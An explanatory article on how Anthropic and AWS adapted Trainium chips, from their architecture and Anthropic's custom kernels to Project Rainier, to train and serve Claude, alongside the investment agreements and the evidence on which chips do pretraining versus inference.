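# How Anthropic and AWS Adapted Trainium Chips to Train and Run Claude

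## The chips and the first agreements, 2023 to 2024

Trainium is a family of AI chips that Amazon designs for its own data centers and rents to customers through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The most important customer is Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium and two rival kinds of chip: GPUs, which most AI developers use and which come mainly from Nvidia, and TPUs, which Google makes. Trainium is designed at Annapurna Labs, an Israeli startup that Amazon bought in 2015 for $350 million. Goldman (2025), in *Inside Amazon’s stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet*, wrote that Amazon wanted to cut costs and be more independent, since Nvidia's chips sell for up to $40,000 each and a single data center may need tens of thousands of them.

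### Computing rate and memory bandwidth

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words turned into numbers, and the chip multiplies them by one matrix after another. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it. After every batch, the chips calculate how to adjust each weight to improve the predictions, then update it. In inference, the finished model answers users by producing one token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, combines the two kinds of work. The model generates many attempts at a task, known as rollouts, using the same computation as inference. A scoring program grades them, and the chips then adjust the weights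 to make good attempts more likely.

A chip's speed at this work depends on its computing rate and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read and write its main memory. A weight in the usual 16-bit format occupies two bytes, and applying it to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A chip that applies each weight it reads to 100 tokens therefore does 100 operations per byte. Trainium2, the second generation of the family, can perform 667 trillion such operations a second and read 2.9 trillion bytes a second, or about 230 operations per byte. Its speed is therefore limited by memory bandwidth when it applies each weight to fewer than about 230 tokens, which leaves its arithmetic units idle part of the time, and by its computing rate above that number.

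Pretraining batches contain millions of tokens, so the chip's computing rate limits the speed. When a model generates answers, memory bandwidth is usually the limit. Each answer grows one token at a time, and although a provider can process many users' answers together, the chip must also fetch the stored context of each conversation. The same limit applies to rollouts, which are also generated text. Reading a long prompt is closer to pretraining, since the chip can process all its tokens at once.

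Amazon chose a different balance between the two rates than its rivals did. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency*, a technical analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put Trainium2 at 226 operations per byte, against 300 to 560 for Google's TPUv6e and Nvidia's H100 and GB200. Trainium2 has more bandwidth for each unit of computing, and the analysis suggested this might be the right choice because many newer models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so they load more weights for the same arithmetic. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis added that Trainium2's bandwidth for its cost suited Anthropic's plans for reinforcement learning.

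### Inside a Trainium2 chip

A Trainium2 chip has eight cores and, according to AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture*, 96 GiB of main memory. AWS's *NeuronCore-v3 Architecture* describes four kinds of engine in each core. The tensor engine multiplies matrices on a grid of 128 by 128 small arithmetic units. One matrix stays in the grid while the other streams through it. The vector engine handles operations in which each result depends on several inputs, such as an average. The scalar engine applies a function, such as an exponential, to one input at a time. The general-purpose engine, a set of eight small processors that run ordinary C code, handles anything else. The tensor engine provides most of the computing power, performing roughly eighty times as many operations a second as the vector engine.

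Each core also has its own 28 MB of fast memory, with about twenty times the bandwidth of the main memory, and a much smaller buffer that collects the results of matrix multiplications. According to AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture Guide for NKI*, the chip has 128 separate engines that copy data between main memory and the cores while the cores compute. A well-written program uses them to fetch the next block of numbers while the cores work on the current one.

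Attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, uses nearly all of these parts. *Difflet* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating images and video on Trainium2, traces it step by step. The tensor engine computes scores for a block of 128 tokens against the rest and leaves them in the small buffer. The vector engine moves the scores into the core's fast memory, masks those that do not count, and keeps track of the largest. The scalar engine takes exponentials and adds them up. A data-movement engine then transposes the table of results, and the tensor engine multiplies it by another matrix. The table of scores can be enormous, but the chip never writes it to main memory, which is slower.

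Trainium2 has eight large cores, while Nvidia's H100 GPU has 528 small matrix units, by Patel and colleagues' count, spread over many processors. GPUs also have caches, where the hardware automatically keeps recently used data close to the processors. Trainium has no caches, and AWS's *The Trainium Memory Hierarchy* explains that the program must therefore specify every movement of data, whether a programmer writes the instructions or AWS's compiler generates them. GPU programmers manage some fast memory by hand too, as the software company BentoML notes in its handbook, but caches handle much of the data movement they don't plan. On Trainium, a poor plan leaves the tensor engine waiting for data.

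Specialized parts also have advantages. Trainium2 has cores dedicated to exchanging data with other chips, whereas on a GPU this traffic competes with computation for the same processors. Patel and colleagues considered Amazon's design much cleaner, but they worried that Amazon must fix the proportions of the engines years in advance, and that if models change, some engines will sit idle while others slow everything down. The software also limits flexibility. AWS lists hardware support for data of varying sizes, but the production software that Ma and colleagues used compiles each program ahead of time for fixed sizes, so shorter inputs need padding.

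Inferentia, Amazon's other family of AI chips, is only for running trained models. AWS launched the first one in 2019, before any Trainium, which is why AWS calls Trainium2 the "third generation" in its documents. The second, Inferentia2, has two cores and 32 GiB of memory, and AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI* covers it together with the first Trainium because the cores are the same. According to Patel and colleagues, the main difference is that Inferentia2 has two ports for links to other chips, while the first Trainium has four. The number of ports matters most in training, which spreads one model over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results.

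### The 2023 agreement

Anthropic had been an AWS customer since 2021 and had tried Trainium before Amazon invested in the company. Gadi Hutt, a product director at Annapurna, told Goldman that the relationship began in 2022, when Anthropic's engineers asked for a chip, declined to say what they would build, and returned after a weekend with a full test report. Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who ran small models on the chip, recalled that some basic functions did not work. Hutt told Semafor that an Anthropic employee also found a compiler flaw that was slowing the chip down.

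In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. It paid $1.25 billion immediately and $2.75 billion the following March, Quartz reported. AWS became Anthropic's "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads". Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic early in 2023 and become its "preferred cloud provider", according to Meyer (2023) in *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic's new AI BFF*.

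The two companies described the chips' role slightly differently. Amazon announced that Anthropic would use Trainium and Inferentia to "build, train, and deploy its future foundation models", and that Anthropic planned to run the majority of its workloads on AWS. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* said it would use the chips "in addition to existing solutions". Neither announcement committed Anthropic to a number of chips or to running a set share of its computing on them, and Anthropic could run most of its workloads on AWS using the Nvidia GPUs that AWS also rents out. Both companies said they would work together on future generations of the chips.

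Anthropic had mostly used chips from companies other than Amazon. Claude had run on Nvidia chips, according to *AI Power Couple Recommits*, a DeepLearning.AI article citing reporting by The Information. Semafor reported that Anthropic had trained its earlier models on both Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon's chips had played at most a minor role. Patel and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that the first Trainium and Inferentia2 had handled some inference for Anthropic, but they did not say how much.

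### What the first generation could do

Patel and colleagues judged those chips uncompetitive for training or running frontier models, the most capable of their day. They blamed weak hardware, slow links between chips and buggy software. Amazon had used the chips for simpler tasks, such as detecting credit card fraud, and for inference, which suited them better. During Amazon's 2024 Prime Day sale, more than 80,000 of them powered a shopping assistant.

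The best evidence that the first Trainium could train a large language model comes from Amazon's own researchers. In *HLAT*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) pretrained two models from scratch, one with 7 billion weights on 1,024 chips and one with 70 billion on 4,096. Each processed 1.8 trillion tokens of mostly public web text, code and scientific writing. The researchers based the design and most settings on Meta's Llama 2 (2023) so that they could compare the results with those of models trained on other hardware. The scores below are percentages, and the average covers all the tasks in the paper, including reading comprehension, common sense and programming.

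| Model | Trained on | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLAT, 7 billion | Trainium | 41.3 | 9.4 | 44.6 |
| OpenLLaMA-2, 7 billion | Google TPUs | 41.1 | 6.8 | 44.9 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Nvidia GPUs | 45.3 | 14.6 | 49.2 |
| HLAT, 70 billion | Trainium | 65.1 | 48.5 | 60.8 |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | Nvidia GPUs | 63.4 | 50.9 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Nvidia GPUs | 68.9 | 56.8 | 64.7 |

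Fan and colleagues called HLAT's quality "on par" with the other models. That is fair for OpenLLaMA but generous for Llama 2, which scored about four points higher than HLAT on average at both sizes. They attributed the gap to less carefully cleaned training data, which is plausible because OpenLLaMA used some of the same data and scored much like HLAT. A faulty chip or compiler would more likely have made training unstable, and the larger HLAT model trained without diverging.

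Trainium can round a number up or down at random, with probabilities set by how close it is to each neighboring value, so that errors in 16-bit arithmetic cancel out on average. This saved time and memory on the small model, but on the large one the errors built up, and the team had to return to doing the sensitive calculations in 32 bits. Frequent hardware faults and network timeouts meant that an early run was up only 78 percent of the time. Software that replaced failed machines and restarted from the last saved point raised this to 99 percent. Debugging changes could require recompiling the program, so the team advised others to develop on a smaller model first.

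HLAT also reported that training cost about 60 percent as much as on Nvidia's A100. Most of that saving came from AWS's prices, since a Trainium server cost $21.50 an hour, or 66 percent of the $32.77 for an A100 server. Trainium was therefore perhaps a tenth faster. The A100 was already a generation behind Nvidia's H100, and the GPU baseline was a 7-billion-weight model on four servers. So HLAT does not contradict SemiAnalysis's verdict. The first Trainium could pretrain a respectable 2023 model at a good price if its users were patient with the software, but the experiment did not involve Claude or a frontier model.

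### The 2024 expansion

In early November 2024 The Information reported, citing an unnamed person involved in the talks, that Amazon was discussing a second investment of several billion dollars and had asked Anthropic to use a large number of servers with Amazon's own chips. Anthropic preferred Nvidia servers on AWS. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter later told Semafor that Anthropic's agreement to use the chips was separate from Amazon's decision to invest. Both accounts can be true if the two contracts were formally separate but the same executives had both in mind.

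Later that month Amazon invested another $4 billion, which brought its total to $8 billion and left it a minority owner. AWS became Anthropic's "primary training partner" as well as its primary cloud provider. Amazon repeated the previous year's promise that Anthropic would use Trainium and Inferentia to train and deploy its future models. In its own statement, Anthropic mentioned only Trainium. It planned to train its "most advanced foundation models" on the chips, and its engineers were already writing low-level code for them.

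Trainium2 made it possible to carry out this promise. It had 3.4 times the first generation's computing rate in 16-bit arithmetic, 3.6 times its memory bandwidth and three times its memory, and AWS could link 64 chips into one machine instead of 16. But Patel and colleagues cautioned that it was not yet "a proven 'training' chip" and expected most of the volume to go to inference.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku on Trainium2

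Claude's first public use of Trainium2 was for inference. On December 3, 2024, Anthropic introduced a faster version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reports "up to 60% faster inference speed" with no loss of accuracy. It presents the release as a preview of what Trainium2 would make possible, alongside plans for a cluster of hundreds of thousands of the chips. AWS's *Introducing latency-optimized inference for foundation models in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) makes the broader claim that, as verified by Anthropic, the model ran "faster on AWS than anywhere else".

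The 60 percent is a comparison with Anthropic's own baseline, as Goldman noted. Anthropic did not give a speed in tokens per second or name the hardware behind the baseline. AWS credited software improvements along with the chip. A provider can also speed up answers on any chip by serving fewer users at a time, which makes each token more expensive. The prices would fit that explanation. The fast version cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a quarter more than the $0.80 and $4 Anthropic charged for the ordinary version. The fast version was available only as a preview, from AWS's Ohio region, while the ordinary one stayed on sale through Anthropic, Bedrock and Google's cloud.

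## Writing Claude's kernels and advising on chip design, 2024 to 2026

A model's speed on Trainium depends on the chip and on the software that turns the model into instructions for the chip. AWS supplies this software, called Neuron, but Anthropic's engineers bypass much of it and write their own instructions for the operations Claude uses.

### From model code to the chip

Researchers usually describe a model in PyTorch or JAX, two Python libraries, as a series of operations on whole matrices. Neuron's compiler must turn these operations into instructions for every engine in every core. According to AWS's *Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)*, the compiler does this in four stages. First, it simplifies the model as a whole, for example by merging neighboring operations. Second, it breaks each operation into loops over small blocks of numbers. Third, it picks hardware instructions for those loops.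 Fourth, it decides where to put each block in memory and in what order to run the instructions.

The compiler relies on general rules because it has to handle any model, so a programmer who knows one model well can often find a better plan. The Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI) lets programmers write their own kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation or a few in a row. A kernel skips the compiler's first three stages and can skip parts of the fourth. AWS's *About Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)* describes two sets of commands, one for working with blocks of numbers and one for direct access to hardware instructions. A separate compiler translates the kernel and preserves the programmer's choices. AWS's *About the NKI Compiler* explains that the main compiler then inserts the result into the rest of the model at a late stage. This lets a team replace one slow operation and leave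 the others to the compiler.

Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, reported that Claude runs on Anthropic's own inference software and entirely on custom NKI kernels. They also relayed AWS's claims about training on Trainium3, which AWS released in December 2025. On models that use every weight for every token, the compiler alone reached 43 percent of the chip's peak 16-bit rate, and hand-written kernels reached about 60 percent. On models that send each token through only a few sub-networks, the compiler reached 20 to 30 percent and hand-written kernels just over 40 percent. If AWS is right, hand-written kernels get at least 1.3 times as much work out of the same chips, which would justify a lot of engineering time at Anthropic's scale. Patel and colleagues expected the compiler to narrow the gap but not to close it for the newest models.

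### One kernel, step by step

*NeuronMLP* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that a kernel repeats to multiply a batch of inputs by a matrix of weights. The data-movement engines copy one tile of inputs and one tile of weights from main memory into the core's fast memory. The tile that will stay in the tensor engine's grid must arrive transposed, with its rows and columns swapped. The tensor engine then multiplies the two tiles. Each pair of tiles covers only 128 of the numbers in each input, so the product is a partial sum, which the small buffer next to the tensor engine adds to the sum so far. If each input is a list of 8,192 numbers, the sum is complete after 64 pairs. The vector and scalar engines then apply the next operation, and a data-movement engine writes the result back to main memory.

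If these steps ran one after another, the tensor engine would often be idle, so each engine follows its own list of instructions. *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity*, by He and Cong, explains that the engines coordinate through shared counters. An engine adds to a counter when it finishes an instruction, and another engine waits until the counter reaches a set number. While the tensor engine multiplies one pair of tiles, the data-movement engines can fetch the next pair and the vector engine can process the previous result.

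The programmer must also choose how many rows of input to process at a time. Song and colleagues tested this on a first-generation Trainium core with a kernel that multiplies its input by one matrix and then another, keeping the intermediate result in fast memory. The kernel does r / (1 + r/B) operations per byte moved, where B is the number of rows processed at a time and r is the width of the intermediate result, here 4,096. The core needs 222 operations per byte to keep its tensor engine busy. At 128 rows the formula gives only 124, and the kernel took 31 milliseconds. At 1,024 rows it gives 819, and the time fell to 11 milliseconds. At 4,096 rows it gives 2,048, but the intermediate result alone would take up 34 MB and the core has only 24 MB of fast memory. The excess spilled into main memory, and the kernel slowed to 12.5 milliseconds.

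### The kernel that Anthropic showed

In December 2025 Jonathan Gray, who leads Anthropic's inference work on Trainium, explained at AWS's re:Invent conference how his team speeds up a kernel. *AWS re:Invent 2025* is Kazuya's machine-made transcript of the talk, and a second transcript by Kazuya gives the same results. Gray declined to reveal Claude's architecture and used a realistic attention kernel as his example. It had three parts: a large matrix multiplication that prepares the inputs to attention, the attention step, and another multiplication that passes the result on to the rest of the model.

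He began with the first multiplication, which already kept the tensor engine busy. Switching it from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubled its speed, because Trainium2 performs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.

Attention was harder to optimize. AWS's profiler, which records each engine's activity to the nanosecond, showed gaps between bursts of matrix multiplication. During the gaps, the vector engine was moving results from one part of the fast memory to another in many small operations, each with its own startup overhead. The team rearranged the tiles so that fewer, larger operations did the same work, which made attention 13 percent faster.

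Another change affected how chips exchange data, which they must do because a large model does not fit on one chip. By default, a chip copies a result from its fast memory to its main memory and sends it to another chip's main memory, and the second chip then copies it into its own fast memory. This delay matters most when the model generates text one token at a time. Trainium can also send data directly from one chip's fast memory to another's, which skips main memory and frees the general-purpose engine from preparing the transfers. Gray gave no figure for the gain.

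The last step was to run the kernel on Trainium3. Gray said that the chip runs 8-bit multiplications at four times the speed. He must have meant four times the 16-bit rate, because Patel and colleagues found that the 8-bit rate only doubled from Trainium2 to Trainium3, though one transcript reads as if he were comparing the two chips' 8-bit rates.

After the software changes, the kernel used about 60 percent of the tensor engine on Trainium2 and over 90 percent on Trainium3. These figures cover only one attention kernel, and Claude also spends time on other layers. Gray did not define utilization. Profilers often report the share of time an engine is active, which tends to be higher than the share of its peak rate it achieves. In one test by Song and colleagues, AWS's matrix kernel kept the tensor engine active 81 percent of the time but reached only 65 percent of the peak rate. Gray's figure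 of over 90 percent is therefore not comparable with the 60 percent that AWS claims for training.

### Softmax and the tensor engine

Utilization rose even though the chip had a faster tensor engine, which would be expected to spend longer waiting for the rest of the chip. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, explained the reason earlier in the same talk. Attention alternates matrix multiplications with softmax, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The vector and scalar engines compute softmax for one block while the tensor engine multiplies the next, so the slower of the two operations determines how fast attention runs.

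Diamant used diagrams without numbers. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Matrix work per block | Softmax per block | Time per block | Tensor engine busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplication | 8 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 8-bit multiplication | 4 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 8-bit multiplication, softmax four times faster | 4 | 2 | 4 | 100% |

Halving the matrix work doesn't speed up attention by itself in this example, because each block still waits 8 units for softmax. Softmax cannot also switch to 8 bits without making the model less accurate. AWS instead built an instruction into Trainium3 that performs softmax four times as fast at the same precision. That cuts softmax to 2 units, so the tensor engine limits the speed again, and attention runs twice as fast as at the start. Nvidia had the same problem with its Blackwell GPUs, according to Patel and colleagues, and doubled the speed of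 exponentials in the next version.

Switching to 8 bits also creates a problem, because 8-bit numbers cover a much narrower range than the usual 16-bit ones. A program can rescale a whole matrix so that its largest value just fits, but if one value is a hundred times larger than the rest, the others shrink to almost zero and become indistinguishable. Microscaling divides the matrix into small groups and rescales each separately, so an outlier reduces precision only in its own group. The extra arithmetic would normally occupy the vector and scalar engines, but Trainium3 has dedicated circuits for it.

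AWS has tested the combined effect on a full model. Diamant reported that Trainium3 generated five times as many tokens per megawatt as Trainium2 when running an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights. The gain also reflects Trainium3's newer manufacturing process, higher memory bandwidth and faster links.

### Anthropic's influence on Neuron and the chips

Both companies say that Anthropic helps shape Trainium. Anthropic wrote in November 2024 that it was contributing to Neuron and working with Annapurna to develop future generations of the chip. Amazon wrote in 2026 that feedback from training Claude shapes the design of the next chips, and that the two engineering teams communicate almost daily about everything from low-level optimization to architectural decisions. Each company made these statements while announcing a new Amazon investment in Anthropic, and neither named a circuit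 or instruction that exists because of Anthropic's advice.

Diamant was more specific about where some ideas came from, but he credited little to Anthropic. He traced Trainium3's efficiency features, such as the faster softmax, to a challenge from AWS's own software team. He said "some customers", whom he did not name, had requested new NKI commands that let programmers set the order of instructions and where data is placed in memory. Anthropic may well have been one of them, since its kernels depend on such control. Diamant also recalled showing the profiler's automatic advice to an Anthropic engineer named Tristan, who called it "the dream of every performance engineer".

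The clearest outside evidence concerns AWS's priorities. Patel and colleagues reported that AWS built most of its Trainium2 chips into 64-chip machines, the larger of two sizes, because Anthropic needed them for inference. AWS also put off until mid-2026 a mode in which a chip's eight cores appear to the programmer as a single device with all the chip's memory. Researchers who run small experiments would like this mode because they could fit larger models without splitting them up. Anthropic's engineers prefer to control the cores directly, and neither they nor Amazon's Bedrock team considered the mode a high priority.

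Trainium3's arithmetic also suits Anthropic. AWS doubled the 8-bit rate and left the 16-bit rate unchanged. Patel and colleagues considered this a drawback for the average customer, who only knows how to train in 16 bits, but not for Anthropic, which has the skills to train in 8. But the choice also saved silicon and power, so Amazon had its own reasons to make it.

Anthropic may have tools that other AWS customers lack. Gray said the general-purpose engine "lets us write arbitrary C code" for operations that suit no other engine. UCLA researchers He and Cong found that AWS's public tools offer no way to do this within an NKI kernel on Trainium2 or Trainium3. They had to work out the format of the compiled program files and insert their own code, which made a memory-lookup module in a DeepSeek model up to 1.14 times as fast. Gray may only have been describing what the hardware can do. If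 Anthropic's kernels do run such code, either AWS gave Anthropic private tools or Anthropic's engineers built their own.

### The difficulty of writing kernels

Few engineers can write this kind of code. In November 2023, two months after Amazon's first investment, Anthropic was expecting a large Trainium cluster and did not have enough such engineers. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the hiring test that Hume designed in response. Candidates optimize a program for a simulated chip that has several units working in parallel and fast memory that must be managed by hand. They use a display of every instruction, similar to Anthropic's tools for Trainium. More than 1,000 people have taken the test, and Anthropic hired dozens of them, including engineers who got its Trainium cluster running.

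Claude has since caught up with most of the candidates. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, matched the best human score within the two-hour limit, though the best people still beat it when they had unlimited time. Hume writes that his colleagues now spend their time on difficult debugging, system design, performance analysis, checking correctness, and simplifying performance code that Claude has written.

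Trainium, whose programming language keeps changing, is harder to learn than a simulated chip. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026), a study by AWS researchers, tested language models on 150 kernel-writing tasks for first-generation Trainium, from single operations to complete parts of a model. A kernel passed if it compiled and its output matched that of a reference program. The study did not measure speed. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 6 percent of the tasks with one attempt and no tools, and 77.3 percent when it could compile and test its kernels on a real chip and revise them over up to ten turns.

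In one condensed example from the study, the model used feedback to correct its kernel over four attempts. The first called a multiplication function that does not exist in NKI, and the second used the right function with tiles of the wrong shape. The third compiled but gave wrong numbers, and the fourth added up the partial sums correctly and passed. The low score without tools thus seems to reflect unfamiliarity with NKI more than an inability to program. A far smaller open model passed 14 percent in a single attempt. Tools may not explain the whole improvement, since Tang and colleagues also gave Opus a prompt with templates for different input shapes and credited that prompt with much of the gain on hard tasks. AWS (2026) has released similar tools for its customers. Since April, coding agents such as Claude Code have been able to use them to write NKI kernels, fix compilation errors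 and find the lines that slow a kernel down.

A correct kernel can still run at less than half the speed the chip allows. In *AccelOpt*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 14 kernels from real language models, most of them written by Neuron's compiler, and calculated the shortest time each could take on the hardware. On Trainium2 the kernels averaged 45 percent of the best possible speed. The researchers then had language models improve them over 16 rounds. In each round, one model proposed changes, another wrote new versions, and a third summarized what had worked for later rounds. The system tested up to 144 versions of a kernel per round and kept the best six. The average rose to 59 percent on Trainium2, and from 49 to 61 percent on the first Trainium.

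Zhang and colleagues could compare their system's results with human work for two kernels. On the first, the system reached 54.6 percent of the possible speed, narrowly beating the best of three expert versions, which reached 52.7 percent. On the second, it improved the only published version from 21.1 to 29.6 percent. It made almost no progress on a kernel whose matrices were too narrow to fill the tensor engine. The study covered only kernels that run on a single core, so it left out the traffic between chips that Gray's team has to manage.

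AWS's own kernels can be improved. Song and colleagues compressed language models by replacing each large weight matrix with two thinner ones, which together need less arithmetic. Merging the two multiplications in the most obvious way made the kernel recalculate each intermediate block 16 times, and it ran 11 times slower than two separate multiplications. Their final version calculates each strip of intermediate results once, keeps it in fast memory, and produces it already transposed for the next step. On the first Trainium, it was on average 1.35 times as fast as AWS's matrix kernel on the same thin matrices and moved less than half as much data to and from main memory.

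That test compares a kernel built for one sequence of operations with a general one, so it mostly measures the benefit of specializing, which is also why Anthropic writes kernels around Claude. In complete models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the average gain shrank to 1.21 times, with about 5 percent compression. The smallest model became noticeably worse at predicting text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 9.75 to 14.32, though Song and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible.

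## Project Rainier and what Claude runs on it, 2025 to 2026

Many of the chips that run Anthropic's kernels are in Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips that AWS announced at the end of 2024 and built for Anthropic. AWS declared the cluster fully operational on October 29, 2025, with nearly 500,000 chips. Amazon described it as 70 percent larger than any AI computing platform in AWS's history. An unnamed person told Albergotti that its data centers are in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi (*AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, 2025). The main campus, in Indiana, could grow to 30 buildings, according to a New York Times report cited in Data Center Frontier's *Amazon’s Project Rainier Sets New Standard for AI Supercomputing at Scale* (2025).

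### From one chip to three states

Each Trainium2 server holds 16 chips, and four servers form an UltraServer of 64 chips. NeuronLink connects the chips within an UltraServer, while the slower Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) connects UltraServers within and between data centers. Amazon writes of "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, but half a million chips would make only about 7,800.

Amazon has not described how Anthropic divides Claude among the chips. Developers usually divide large models so that the most frequent exchanges between chips use the fastest links. If each chip holds a slice of every matrix, it can compute only part of each result, and the chips must combine their parts before the next step begins. A large model repeats this exchange in each of its dozens of layers for every token it generates, so the exchange belongs on NeuronLink. The 64 chips of an UltraServer have about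 6.6 trillion bytes of memory in total, enough for some 3 trillion 16-bit weights if the chips store nothing else.

Pretraining needs many more chips than that, so developers also divide the data. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average the adjustments they calculate, which keeps the copies identical. This exchange can wait until the end of each batch, but it is large. A model with a trillion weights would produce 2 trillion bytes of adjustments at two bytes each, which EFA would carry.

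Inference needs much less communication than training. A copy of the model that fits on one UltraServer can handle requests without exchanging data with the rest of the cluster, so sites in three states can serve Claude independently. Training one model across all three would require fast links over hundreds of miles. Data Center Frontier wrote that the design lets scattered data centers operate as one training system, but neither the publication nor Amazon described a Claude training run that spanned the three states.

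### Half a million chips or a million

Published chip counts for Rainier differ by a factor of two. In October 2025, Amazon said the cluster had nearly 500,000 chips and gave a separate figure of more than a million Trainium2 chips for Claude. Amazon wrote in the announcement's summary that Claude was "now" on more than a million chips, but wrote in the main text that it expected Claude to reach that number by the end of the year. Albergotti wrote the same day that Claude was already running on a million chips, all of them in Rainier.

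Rainier most likely holds about half of the million chips, and other AWS data centers hold the rest. Amazon still gave Rainier's size as nearly half a million chips in April 2026. But Diamant told Albergotti that Rainier could potentially deliver 1,300 exaflops, or 1,300 quintillion operations a second. A Trainium2 chip performs about 1.3 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so that total would take about a million chips. Diamant may have been including chips outside the cluster or a planned expansion. Albergotti's figure of roughly a gigawatt for Rainier's power demand may include them too.

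### Five times the compute

AWS has also promoted Rainier as giving Anthropic five times as much computing power as before, but has described the baseline in two ways. In July 2025, Data Center Frontier quoted Gadi Hutt of Annapurna comparing Rainier with Anthropic's "current largest training cluster". In October, Amazon compared it with the computing power Anthropic had used to train its previous models. Hutt was comparing the speed of two clusters. Amazon could have meant the same, or it could have meant the total computation in a training run, which also depends on how long the run lasts.

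AWS did not give the older cluster's size, its type of chip or the number format behind the comparison. The format matters because an UltraServer's peak rate is about 43 quadrillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 83 quadrillion in 8-bit. Data Center Frontier gives 332 quadrillion, but for "sparse" 8-bit arithmetic, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Using the sparse figure for Rainier and the 16-bit figure for the older cluster would make the ratio almost eight times as large as using 16-bit for both. Nothing suggests that AWS did this, but outsiders cannot check the claim without knowing the format.

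The claim is also about capacity, and Anthropic doesn't have to use all of it for training. If Rainier were five times as fast as the older cluster but trained for only eight hours a day, it would do 1.7 times as much training as the older cluster running around the clock. If only half of its chips trained during those hours, it would do less than the older cluster.

### How much of the work is training

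Both companies have said since 2023 that Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's chips. In October 2025 Amazon wrote that the million chips would handle "training and inference", and in April 2026 it wrote that Anthropic was using Rainier to train and deploy Claude. It also called AWS Anthropic's "primary training and cloud provider". In these statements, the companies don't specify how much of the chips' work is training or which stage of training they are used for.

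Albergotti reported that in October 2025 most of the chips were running inference, and that Anthropic used a portion of them for training in the evenings, pausing these runs during the day when more people were using Claude. He did not name a source, but the schedule makes sense. Idle chips still cost money at night, and developers can stop training and resume it from the last saved copy of the weights, as Amazon's researchers did after hardware failures. However, developers usually pretrain a frontier model continuously for weeks or months, and stopping for most of each day would at least double that time, so evening sessions are better suited to smaller experiments and reinforcement learning.

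Analysts at SemiAnalysis say that Anthropic does most of its pretraining on Google's TPUs. In Sequoia Capital's mid-2026 interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the SemiAnalysis founder said that TPUs do all of Anthropic's training, "on the pre-training side at least". He said Anthropic runs a lot of its inference on Trainium and GPUs and not much on TPUs. In September, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) wrote in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that Anthropic had committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training but also for inference. In October, Chen and Patel (2026) reported in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Anthropic was using Trainium2 and Trainium3 for production inference and reinforcement learning rollouts.

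Chen and Patel also explained why Trainium had been less suitable for research training. A company that serves a finished model runs the same operations for months, so it is worth writing kernels for each of them. Researchers constantly try new designs, which may need operations that nobody has yet optimized for the chip. They need software that supports many operations without special work, and Trainium's software did not do this well enough.

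These three accounts come from one firm, so they are not independent of each other, and Patel made his remark about pretraining in passing while discussing another company's model. But the accounts fit Albergotti's report, and they do not necessarily contradict Amazon, since a cluster that generates rollouts for Claude helps train it even if it never pretrains a model. The evening training runs that Albergotti described may also have been rollouts.

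SemiAnalysis did not say which chips update the weights after Trainium generates the rollouts. If TPUs do this, Anthropic must keep copying the updated weights to Trainium so that new rollouts come from a recent version of the model. The two chips must also compute nearly the same probability for each token. The update depends on these probabilities, so small rounding differences can push the weights in slightly wrong directions.

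*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) comes closest of any source to linking a named model's training to Trainium. It states that Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 had most of their training and inference infrastructure on TPUs and Trainium. Because the sentence combines two models, two chips and two kinds of work, it would be true even if Anthropic had pretrained Opus 4.5 entirely on TPUs. The 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Trainium2 involved only inference.

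The evidence therefore suggests that Anthropic has used Trainium mainly for Claude's inference and rollouts, and has done most pretraining on TPUs. None of these accounts identifies a Claude model that Anthropic pretrained on Trainium, though it may have pretrained smaller or experimental models on the chips without announcing it. Anthropic may have partly fulfilled its 2024 plan to train its most advanced models on Trainium by using the chips for reinforcement learning.

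### One model on three kinds of chip

Claude's users usually cannot tell which type of chip is running the model. Anthropic serves Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Each platform needs its own optimizations, but Anthropic holds them all to strict equivalence standards, according to snowan's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, a set of notes on an Anthropic engineering report from September 2025.

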